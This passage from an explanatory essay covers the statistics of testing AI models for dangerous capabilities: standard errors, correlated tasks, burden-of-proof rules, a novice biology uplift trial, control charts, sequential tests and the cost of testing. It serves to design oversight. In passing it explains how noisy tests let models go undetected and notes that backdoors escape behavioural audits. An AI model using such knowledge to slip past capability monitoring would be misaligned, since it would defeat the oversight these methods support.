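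Evaluators often leave out the standard error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating standard errors, reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

The usual error bars also become unreliable when a test is small, as expert-written tests tend to be. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true scores. With 100 tasks, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every task, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate true score instead of at the observed one. *How to Run Statistics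 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also rates the Wilson interval among the best for small pass-or-fail tests.

The difference matters most for low thresholds, such as a 10% success rate at writing code that spreads through a network. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing 20 independent tasks in a row. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until the test has 29 tasks.

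### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula assumes that every task adds fresh information. Many tests contain groups of related tasks, and a model that fails one task in a group is more likely to fail the others. For groups of equal size,

effective number of tasks = *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the total number of results, *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. If *ρ* is zero, every result counts in full. If *ρ* is one, each group counts as a single task.

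Miller measured this effect on public tests. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was three times what the simple formula gives, so it carried about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. A mathematics test has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 1.9 times what the formula gives, so its 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

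A hacking test might have 50 tasks, made up of five steps against each of ten networks. If results within each network have a correlation of 0.25, the 50 tasks give only as much precision as 25 independent ones, and the standard error of a 50% success rate is 10 percentage points instead of 7.

Repeated runs of the same task also form a group. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes *ρ* for these groups as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from the model's inconsistency on a single task, and only that part shrinks with more runs of each task.

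In an example of Miller's, the tasks' probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes *ρ* one third. If a developer runs 50 such tasks ten times each, the 500 results give the same precision as running 125 independent tasks once each. The standard error is 4.5 points, twice the 2.2 points that an evaluator would get by treating all 500 results as independent. However many times the developer runs these 50 tasks, the precision cannot exceed that of 150 independent tasks run once each.

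Inconsistency alone can be large when models work as agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a standard set of programming tasks. The score for the same model and tools varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. In the standard example, 6 points is about two months of progress.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same task, from data noise, the error from the choice of tasks. Rerunning a test on the same tasks shows only the prediction noise. A developer that gets nearly the same score ten times may think the score is precise, although another equally good set of tasks could give a quite different score.

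Data noise matters less when a developer compares two models on the same tasks, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Wang shows that on a test of 164 programming problems, comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated runs can reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. This helps a developer tell whether a new model is better than the last one. But to tell whether the new model has passed 50%, the developer also needs to know the old model's true score, and the estimate of that score still contains data noise.

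*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, but it is usually the one that matters for a dangerous capability, since attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in the test. NIST shows that a statistical model that also estimates the difficulty of each question can reduce the uncertainty, though this requires further assumptions.

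### Power when the developer needs proof of danger

A test's power is the probability that it signals when the model is a stated distance past the threshold. It depends on the noise and on the rule for turning a score into a signal. A cautious scientist might use the proof-of-danger rule and signal only if the 95% lower bound exceeds 50%, so that luck alone is unlikely to explain the high score.

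With a one-sided 5% error rate, the lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the score. A model must score about 62% to trigger a signal with 50 independent tasks, or about 54% with 400.

The probability of a signal, plotted against the true score, forms an S-shaped curve. A perfect test would give a vertical step at the 50% threshold, with no signals below it and certain detection above it. With 50 tasks, the curve rises gradually, from near zero at a true score of 45% to 5% at the threshold, 41% at a true score of 60%, and 88% at 70%. With 400 tasks, it is much closer to a step, rising from 5% at the threshold to 99% at a true score of 60%.

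Evaluators often aim for 80% power. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect. For one model and a fixed threshold of 50%, it becomes

distance past the threshold = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5/√*n*.

The 1.645 puts the signal line far enough above 50% to limit false alarms, and the 0.842 puts the model far enough above that line to trigger a signal four times out of five.

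| Independent tasks | Score needed for a signal | True score for 80% power | Overshoot in effective compute | Months past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 68% | 3.4x | 6.4 |
| 100 | 58% | 62% | 2.4x | 4.5 |
| 200 | 56% | 59% | 1.8x | 3.2 |
| 400 | 54% | 56% | 1.5x | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 54% | 1.3x | 1.4 |

With 50 tasks, noise alone can therefore add nearly as much overshoot as the longest wait under a 4x testing rule. Going from 50 to 400 tasks brings the 80% point 11 points closer to the threshold, but the next 600 tasks bring it only 2 points closer. Getting it within one point of the threshold would take about 15,500 tasks. A developer that already has several hundred independent tasks will usually gain more from testing more often than from adding tasks.

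These figures are best cases. If the 50 tasks are the hacking steps, which provide only as much information as 25 independent tasks, the true score has to reach about 75% for 80% power, an overshoot of 5.6x. Adding tasks also doesn't reduce errors that affect every task alike, such as poor prompting.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Under a proof-of-safety rule, the developer instead treats the model as past the threshold and signals unless the 95% upper bound is below 50%. To avoid a signal, the model must score about 38% or lower with 50 tasks, or about 46% or lower with 400 tasks.

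The table gives the probability of a signal under each rule.

| True score | Proof of danger, 50 tasks | Proof of danger, 400 tasks | Proof of safety, 50 tasks | Proof of safety, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 59% | 1% |
| 45% | 1% | 0% | 83% | 36% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 55% | 17% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 60% | 41% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

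Noise now makes alarms early instead of late. With 50 tasks, the probability of a signal reaches one half when the true score is about 38%, 4.2 months before the crossing. With 400 tasks, it reaches one half 1.5 months before. Extra tasks therefore give the developer fewer early alarms. A model at or past the threshold goes undetected at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of tasks.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show, after a full round of testing, that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this might happen during "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. It invoked this provision in 2025. Like a rule based on a 95% bound, the provision treated doubt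 about whether a model was below the threshold as a reason to apply the safeguards. But it required a compelling case instead of a statistical bound, so its error rates can't be calculated.

### The case for each rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses both rules. Its *Unified Guidance* (2009), a statistical manual for groundwater near waste sites, first presumes that a well meets the pollution standard. The operator has to begin a clean-up only if the lower bound on the pollution is above the standard. Once a clean-up is required, the presumption reverses, and the clean-up counts as a success only when the upper bound is below the standard. EPA says it requires proof of pollution at the start because clean-ups are expensive and difficult.

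The same argument supports requiring proof of danger for AI. Stronger safeguards cost money, block some legitimate users and can delay a release. A developer with several thresholds and frequent tests will also get many false alarms if every inconclusive test raises an alarm. Staff may then stop taking alarms seriously. An alarm under the proof-of-safety rule also gives them little information. With 50 tasks, it could come from a model at 35% or one at 90%, which need very different safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic's policy called for another assessment after an upgrade, to check that the model did not also need the next level of safeguards.

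However, a late alarm may do far more harm than an early one. A developer can relax unnecessary safeguards after a better test, but it cannot get back the weights of an under-protected model once someone steals them. The choice between the rules depends mainly on how many months of unneeded safeguards are worth accepting to avoid one month without needed ones. For a threshold tied to mass casualties, this favours requiring proof of safety, provided that the safeguards are affordable.

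Incentives also favour requiring proof of safety. Under the proof-of-danger rule, a company that wants to avoid a signal benefits from a small, noisy test. If the model's true score is 60%, the company has a 59% chance of avoiding a signal with 50 tasks and a 1% chance with 400. If the company must instead show that the model is safe, a safe model will often fail a small test, so the company has a reason to pay for more tasks.

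EPA also warns against choosing a confidence level without checking power. A developer can truthfully report that its rule raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, even though the test would miss most models whose true score is 60%. Under either rule, the number of tasks determines how long the evidence stays inconclusive. With 50 tasks, scores between about 38% and 62% are inconclusive, and the model in the standard example takes 8.4 months to grow through that range. With 400 tasks, the range is narrower and the model grows through it in three months.

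### How misses multiply the interval

If each test independently has power *q*, the chance that the first signal comes on test *k* is (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹*q*, and the mean number of tests to a signal is 1/*q*. The mean is 1.25 tests at 80% power, 2 at 50%, and 5 at 20%.

The first test comes half an interval after the crossing on average, and each miss adds a full interval. For an interval *T* between tests,

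mean wait for a signal = *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2).

With six months between tests, the mean wait for detection is 4.5 months at 80% power, 9 months at 50% and 27 months at 20%. Under the proof-of-safety rule, power is at least 95% once the capability passes the threshold, so missed detections add at most about a third of a month to the mean wait.

Constant power is a fair assumption when a developer keeps testing a finished model without changing it. When a model is improving, each test is more likely than the last to detect that it has crossed the threshold. Suppose a model crosses halfway between two six-monthly tests, with 50 new tasks in each test and the burden on proof of danger. Its true score is 58% at the first test after the crossing, which has 32% power, and 75% at the second, which has 97% power. The mean wait from crossing to detection is 7.2 months. If the model had stayed at 58%,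 the mean wait would have been nearly 16 months, although the overshoot would have stayed at 8 points. With 400 tasks per test, the mean wait for the improving model falls to 3.3 months, close to the three-month minimum under this schedule.

An evaluator who looks at each result separately also ignores information from earlier tests. Rules for combining successive tests can recover some of it.

### Why repeating the same tasks is different

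The 1/*q* formula assumes that bad luck on one test is independent of bad luck on the next. This is false if the developer reuses the same tasks, because the data noise stays the same. A set of tasks that is unusually hard for one model will probably be hard for its close successor too.

Suppose half of all possible task sets have 80% power against a certain model, and the other half have 20%. If the developer draws a new set for each round, the average power is 50% and the mean number of tests to detection is two. If the developer draws one set and keeps it, the mean is 1.25 tests with a good set and 5 with a bad one, or about 3.1 overall. In the extreme case, where an unchanged model gives the same answers every time, a fixed set that misses the capability once will miss it in every later round.

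Averaging a score over many runs reduces its error, but a larger share of the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, the errors in two single-run scores on the same tasks have a correlation of one third. If each score is the average of ten runs, the correlation rises to five sixths, so most of the remaining error will recur the next time those tasks are used.

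Using new tasks in every round would restore the independence, but it would cost more and rule out the precise comparison between models that Wang recommends. A developer can keep some tasks to measure progress and replace the rest to get a fresh estimate of the model's current capability.

### A trial with 153 novices

Noise is hardest to reduce when each result requires a human participant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with work relevant to making a virus. Of the 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on harmless tasks that resemble the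 steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial gave no evidence that AI increased success, but the data were compatible with AI making success two and a half times as likely.

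The trial was large enough to detect the effect Hong and colleagues expected. They had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would have taken more than 300 people in each group.

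Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks and counted partial progress. Cell culture showed the clearest difference, with 68.8% success in the AI group and 55.3% in the other (one-sided *P* = 0.059). Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues carried out the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it suggests a modest benefit that the completion rates were too low to show.

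The two burden-of-proof rules lead to opposite decisions on this trial. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' success rate, a developer that required proof of danger would keep its existing safeguards, because both estimates are below a twofold increase and their intervals include the possibility of no effect. A developer that required proof of safety would strengthen its safeguards, because both intervals also include increases of more than twofold.

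Repeating the trial would be a slow remedy. At 36% power, detecting a doubling of the odds would take 2.8 trials on average, each with eight weeks of laboratory work plus time for recruitment and analysis. Hong and colleagues finished the sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026. A second trial using the newer models available by then would measure a different effect.

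## Control charts and the trade between false alarms and delay

A model with a true score of 50% has about a one in six chance of scoring 58% or more on a test of 50 tasks, but only about a one in thirty chance of averaging 58% or more over three such tests. Luck is therefore a much poorer explanation for a high average over three tests than for a single high score.

Quickest detection is the statistical study of when to act on accumulating evidence of this kind. A stream of measurements changes at some unknown moment, and the observer wants to notice the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the conflict with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500. With the alarm threshold at 2, their chart detects the change after 60 samples. Lowering the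 threshold to 1 would make the chart react much faster, but it causes a false alarm at sample 112.

Two numbers describe how well a rule balances false alarms against delay. The first is the average run length to a false alarm, which is the mean number of measurements before a signal when nothing has changed. The second is the delay, which is the mean number of measurements between a real change and the signal. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that statisticians use the average run length instead of the probability of a false alarm because that probability is not well defined when nobody can say how likely a change is at each moment.

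### Shewhart's limits

The oldest control chart, named after Walter Shewhart, looks only at the latest measurement. If *μ* is the reference level and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, the chart signals when

|*x* − *μ*| > 3*σ*.

If noise is normally distributed and the control limits are three standard deviations above and below the mean, a measurement falls outside the limits by chance 0.27% of the time, so a false alarm occurs every 370 samples on average (1/0.0027). After the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away. Each sample then has a 2.3% chance of triggering a signal, so the mean delay is 44 samples.

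### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, in 1954. It converts each measurement to standard units, *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, and keeps a running total:

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − *k*).

The chart signals when *C* passes a decision line *h*. The allowance *k* makes *C* tend to fall while the mean stays at the reference level. The reset at zero keeps *C* from becoming negative during a long quiet period, which would delay the signal when the mean later rose. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives the usual advice to set *k* at half the shift to be detected, so *k* = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

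The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with 15 random measurements. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh measurement. All 15 measurements stay within Shewhart's limits of 35 and 65. The CUSUM is 0.14 after the seventh measurement. The eighth measurement is 59.8, or 1.95 in standard units, so the CUSUM rises to 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. Over the next four measurements it rises to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. With *h* = 5, the chart signals on the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the change.

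### Roberts's moving average

In 1959, S. W. Roberts proposed a chart that gives old measurements less and less weight. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is

*w*ᵢ = *λz*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ₋₁,

where *λ* is the weight on the newest measurement. At *λ* = 1 it becomes a Shewhart chart, and at small values it behaves more like a CUSUM. The alarm line settles at *L*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)). With the common choice of *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the chart signals when the weighted average is 0.98 standard deviations from the reference level.

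The textbook chapter gives the mean number of samples before each chart signals, when the charts watch for movement in both directions.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart, three-sigma | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | EWMA, *λ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
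| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The charts with memory detect a one-sigma shift four times as fast as Shewhart's, with fewer false alarms. Their advantage disappears for shifts of about three sigma, where a single measurement is usually enough. A developer watching for dangerous capability needs to detect only rises and can drop the lower half of the chart, which doubles the run length to a false alarm. *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics software, gives 931 samples for the one-sided CUSUM. The figure for a one-sided three-sigma rule is 741.

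### What the optimality theorems say

Lorden (1971) asked which rule gives the shortest delay among all rules whose average run length to a false alarm is at least some number *γ*. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, recounts that he measured delay by its mean when both the moment of the change and the measurements before it are the least favourable possible. Lorden proved that the CUSUM's delay approaches the best achievable as *γ* grows. Moustakides (1986) then proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for every *γ* of at least 1. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) cites both results. Both theorems assume independent measurements and known distributions before and after the change.

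Shewhart's chart is optimal for a different goal. According to Xie and colleagues, it gives the highest chance of catching a change on the first measurement after it happens, for a given rate of false alarms.

The theory also puts a price on caution. With *k* = 0.5, the quantity *z* − *k* is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the measurement is if the mean has risen by one standard deviation than if it has not. Adding these logarithms multiplies the ratios. When nothing has changed, the product reaches *e*ʰ by chance with a probability of at most about *e*⁻ʰ, so every extra unit of *h* makes false alarms roughly *e* times rarer. After a real change, the total climbs by a constant amount per measurement on average, so every extra unit of *h* costs the same number of further measurements. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the permitted time between false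 alarms:

delay ≈ ln *γ*/*D*,

where *D* is the average evidence per measurement after the change, equal to *δ*²/2 for a shift of *δ* standard deviations.

In the SAS figures, raising *h* from 4 to 6 lengthens the run to a false alarm from 335 samples to 2,553, but lengthens the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift only from 8.4 samples to 12.4. The same protection against false alarms adds much more delay when the shift is small, because halving the shift size *δ* cuts the evidence in each measurement to a quarter.

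### The charts in the standard example

In the standard example, the control chart uses the 50% threshold as its reference level. With 50 independent tasks, one standard error is 7.07 points. If the developer tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of 1.1, the true score rises by 10 × log₂ 1.1 = 1.375 points between tests, or 0.19 standard errors.

Suppose a model crosses the threshold halfway between two tests. Without noise, the CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 runs as follows.

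| Test after the crossing | True score | Standard errors above the threshold | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 54.8% | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 57.6% | 1.07 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 60.3% | 1.46 | 0.96 | 2.85 |
| 9 | 61.7% | 1.65 | 1.15 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 63.1% | 1.85 | 1.35 | 5.35 |

The total passes 5 on the tenth test, 4.7 months after the model crosses the threshold. The total does not move for the first three tests because the model is still less than half a standard error past the threshold.

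A three-sigma rule signals only when a single score exceeds 71%. The true score would take 15 tests to reach that level, but random variation can push a measured score above it sooner. The chance of a signal is 2% on the fifth test, 12% on the tenth and 22% on the twelfth. These probabilities give a mean of 11.7 tests, or 5.6 months after the crossing. The CUSUM therefore signals about two tests, or a month, sooner.

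With a test at every 4x, the true score rises 20 points between tests, or 2.8 standard errors. A model that crosses the threshold halfway between two tests is 1.4 standard errors past it at the next test and 4.2 at the one after. The three-sigma rule will usually signal on the second of these. The CUSUM has only about a 40% chance of signalling by then, because it takes more than one high score to bring its total to 5. At this spacing, the scores it carries over from earlier tests add almost no useful information, since the previous test measured a much weaker model.

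### Steady growth instead of a sudden shift

The optimality theorems assume a process that jumps to a new level and stays there. They do not apply to the standard example, because the score keeps climbing and there is no single distribution after the change. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* compares five charts under gradual change and notes that such drift is also common in industry.

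The charts still work under drift, and their run lengths are known. If the mean rises by *g* standard errors per test, the CUSUM total starts to grow after *k*/*g* tests and then grows with the square of the time. It reaches *h* after about

*k*/*g* + √(2*h*/*g*)

tests. For the standard example this is 2.6 + 7.2, or a little under ten. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, the manual page for a statistics package, reproduces published values for a chart with *k* = 0.5 and a slightly higher line of 5.62. The mean run length is 14.7 samples at a drift of 0.1 per sample and 5.5 at a drift of 0.5. The formula gives 15.6 and 5.7 for the same chart, so it errs slightly on the late side.

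The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart does about as well. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) studies Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts. Its EWMA figures, which Knoth reproduces in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, are for a chart that gives a false alarm every 465 samples on average. That chart takes a mean of 9.3 samples to detect a drift of 0.18 and 7.9 samples to detect a drift of 0.24.

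Steady growth changes two of the textbook conclusions. First, the charts differ less in speed. The CUSUM detected a one-sigma jump four times as fast as a three-sigma rule, but it is only about a fifth faster in the standard example, because a growing model soon becomes easy for any rule to detect. Second, reducing false alarms adds less delay. Making them ten times rarer requires raising *h* by about 2.3 units, which adds 4.6 tests to the delay after a one-sigma jump but only about 1.5 in the standard example.

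The textbook comparison does hold for a finished model that stays just past the threshold. If a model's true score is 57% and the developer tests it repeatedly with new tasks, a three-sigma rule takes 44 tests to signal and the CUSUM takes about ten. A company that keeps one model in service for a long time would gain more from a CUSUM than a company that replaces its models quickly.

### A baseline that does not stay still

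An average run length of 931 tests applies to a model that stays exactly at the threshold. A model that follows the standard schedule of improvement spends only a few tests close to the threshold, and before those it is so far below that a false alarm is very unlikely. Under the three-sigma rule, the chance of any false alarm before it crosses the threshold is about 0.2%. The factory settings therefore guard against false alarms far more than this developer needs, and they delay detection as a result.

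A looser rule shortens the delay but raises more false alarms. The proof-of-danger rule, for example, signals at a score of about 62% with 50 tasks. If the model stayed at the threshold, this rule would give a false alarm once every 20 tests on average. For a model whose capability is growing, the total chance of a false alarm before it crosses the threshold is about 10%, and the mean time to detection falls from 5.6 months to 2.5.

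Average delay may also be the wrong thing to minimise. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the usual criteria may not suit cases where a change must be detected within a fixed window. A release date creates such a window. If a model crosses the threshold three months before release, six tests take place in that time. The three-sigma rule has a 6% chance of signalling on at least one of them, and the looser rule has a 65% chance.

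The looser rule produces too many false alarms if progress stalls just below the threshold or if the developer tracks a dozen capabilities at once.

Factories usually have to estimate their reference level and noise from past production, and the uncertainty in those estimates calls for wider control limits. In the textbook chapter's example, which uses a preliminary study of 100 measurements, the EWMA limits have to widen from 2.938 to 3.384 standard deviations to be 90% sure of the intended run length. A developer that uses the threshold as its reference level doesn't have to estimate that level, because the threshold is 50% by definition, but it still has to know the noise.

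### A handful of tests

Control charts were developed for factories, where a sample takes minutes. In the standard example, testing at every 1.1x increase requires 24 rounds a year, which is feasible for automated tests but not for laboratory trials with volunteers. With one or two rounds a year, a chart that needs ten samples to find a one-sigma shift is no help, and the size and power of each test matter much more than the rule for combining them.

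Even where frequent testing is possible, the CUSUM chart shortens the delay only slightly. Running a 50-task test at every 1.1x increase in effective compute uses about 360 tasks per doubling. The developer could instead run one 360-task test per doubling, with a standard error of 2.6 points, and apply the three-sigma rule to the result. A model that crosses the threshold halfway between two of these tests has a 14% chance of triggering a signal on the next one and is almost certain to trigger it on the one after. The mean delay is 4.9 months, compared with 4.7 months for the CUSUM on small tests. The small tests also give the developer a chance to catch a large, sudden jump within two weeks.

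A developer that opens a new chart for a new generation of models can also start the CUSUM at *h*/2 instead of zero, since the new generation may already be past the threshold at its first test. Factory inspectors may do the same after a machine is adjusted, in case the adjustment failed. The textbook chapter reports that this cuts the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 samples to 6.4 and shortens the run to a false alarm only from 465 samples to 430.

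### Errors that repeat

All the run lengths above assume that each test's error is independent of the last and that its size is known, but both assumptions often fail.

If the 50 tasks come in related groups, so that the true standard error is 10 points instead of 7.07, a limit set at three nominal standard errors is only 2.1 true standard errors away. For a model at the threshold, the one-sided three-sigma rule then gives a false alarm every 59 tests instead of every 741, and the CUSUM's run length falls from 931 tests to about 94.

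Reusing the same tasks does more lasting damage, because the error from the choice of tasks shifts every score in the same direction and the CUSUM accumulates it. If a third of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, a task set that is one standard deviation too easy raises every score by 0.58 standard errors. The CUSUM then signals after about 35 tests on average for a model exactly at the threshold. A task set that is one standard deviation too hard delays the signal by about three tests for a model whose capability is growing.

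Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM for dependent data that conditions each likelihood ratio on all earlier measurements. The logarithmic law still holds for this version when false alarms are rare. To use it, the developer has to know how the errors depend on each other. That takes a long record of tests, which a developer rarely has for a new capability.

The test itself can change too. Many evaluations use a second AI model to mark the answers, and its supplier may update it. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation services, treats a silent change of the marking model as a long-term risk and compares each run with baselines over two earlier periods. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 publicly offered model services every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. A stronger model and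 a more generous marker can look the same on a control chart. The developer can distinguish them by retesting one old model with frozen weights in every round, because if that model's score also moves, the test has changed.

### Sequential tests on language models

Since 2024, some researchers have applied these methods to language models, mostly to detect unwanted changes in deployed models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed models should be monitored as factories monitor production. Each interaction yields a score, such as an error or refusal rate, and an alarm sounds when a running statistic crosses a threshold set to control false alarms. Xie also warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when the monitored system learns or adapts.

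*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that control charts can work well when measurements are plentiful. Its method requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gives to the candidate tokens. This costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for an alternative based on benchmark questions. The method reports a change only when its statistic is at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and also high in absolute terms. Hourly checks on 189 services add up to about 550,000 in four months, so a three-sigma rule would have produced more than 700 false alarms even if the noise were normally distributed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users who see only the model's output. Both methods detect that a model has changed, which is much easier than detecting whether it has become dangerous.

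*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequential test that detected changes in how toxic a model's output was and how well it translated, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a specific prompt. A dangerous skill that shows up in only a few tasks out of thousands would pose the same difficulty.

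A chart's settings may also fail to carry over from one model to the next. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules for deteriorating dialogues on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM detected 6 of 18 deteriorating dialogues in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule on a different score detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. In ordinary dialogues the decline began at the first turn, so there was no normal period from which to learn a baseline. These results give developers who tune a chart on last year's models a reason to check its false-alarm rate again on new ones.

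### Stopping a test early

Anytime-valid tests, a related family of methods, apply within a single evaluation. If testers look at the score after every task and stop as soon as it seems high enough, an ordinary 95% interval is no longer valid, because each look is another chance for a lucky score to cross the threshold. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that paid evaluations often stop early, for instance when the budget runs out.

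An anytime-valid test allows testers to stop whenever they like. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each task by a factor, called an e-value, whose average is at most 1 if the model is at or below the threshold. For such a model, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that, in the simplest case, the test is the same as Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without a lower stopping line.

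To test a threshold of 50% against a suspected true score of 70%, the developer multiplies a running product by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for every success and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for every failure. At a true score of 70%, the logarithm of the product grows by 0.082 per task on average, so the product takes about ln 20/0.082 = 36 tasks to reach 20. At a true score of 90%, it takes about 12. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves the general result that the expected number of observations is the logarithm of the evidence required, divided by the average growth in the logarithm per observation.

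The saving is attractive when an expert needs a day to mark each task, but it depends on a good guess of the model's success rate. With these factors, a model with a 60% success rate adds almost no evidence on average, and the test may never signal. If the developer instead guesses 60% and uses factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the test needs about 150 tasks to signal for the same model.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build intervals for a model's score on a fixed set of questions that remain valid no matter how often testers check the results. They use earlier models' records to choose the most informative questions, but find that picking questions at random sometimes works better. Their guarantee covers only the questions in the set. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles related tasks by treating each group of dependent items as one unit of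 evidence, which protects the guarantee but leaves fewer units.

A developer could carry the evidence over from one model to the next, but weak early models would then delay the alarm. Fifty tasks with a model that succeeds 40% of the time reduce the logarithm of the product by 8.6. A successor that succeeds 70% of the time would then need about 140 tasks to trigger the alarm, instead of 36. The CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting at zero, but it replaces the lifetime guarantee with a limit on how often false alarms occur.

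### Weighing the costs

None of these methods determines how rare false alarms should be. Duncan answered that question for factories in *The Economic Design of X¯ Charts used to Maintain Current Control* (1956) by putting a price on every outcome. According to *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* (Goel, Jain and Wu, 1968), his model finds the sample size, control limit and sampling interval that together minimize total loss.

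A simplified version fits the quantities used so far. Let a round of testing cost *c*, a false alarm cost *F* and a month past the threshold without detection cost *M*. Let *α* be the chance of a false alarm per round, *q* the power, *T* the interval in months and *r* the expected number of crossings per month. Since the mean wait for a signal is *T*(1/*q* − 1/2),

cost per month = (*c* + *αF*)/*T* + *rMT*(1/*q* − 1/2).

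Long intervals save on tests and false alarms but lengthen the delay. The two terms balance at

*T* = √[(*c* + *αF*)/(*rM*(1/*q* − 1/2))].

Suppose a round costs 1 unit, a false alarm costs 5, each month a crossing goes undetected costs 10, and a crossing happens once every two years. If each round has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the best interval between rounds is two months. If an undetected month costs 1,000 units instead of 10, the best interval is a tenth as long, about six days.

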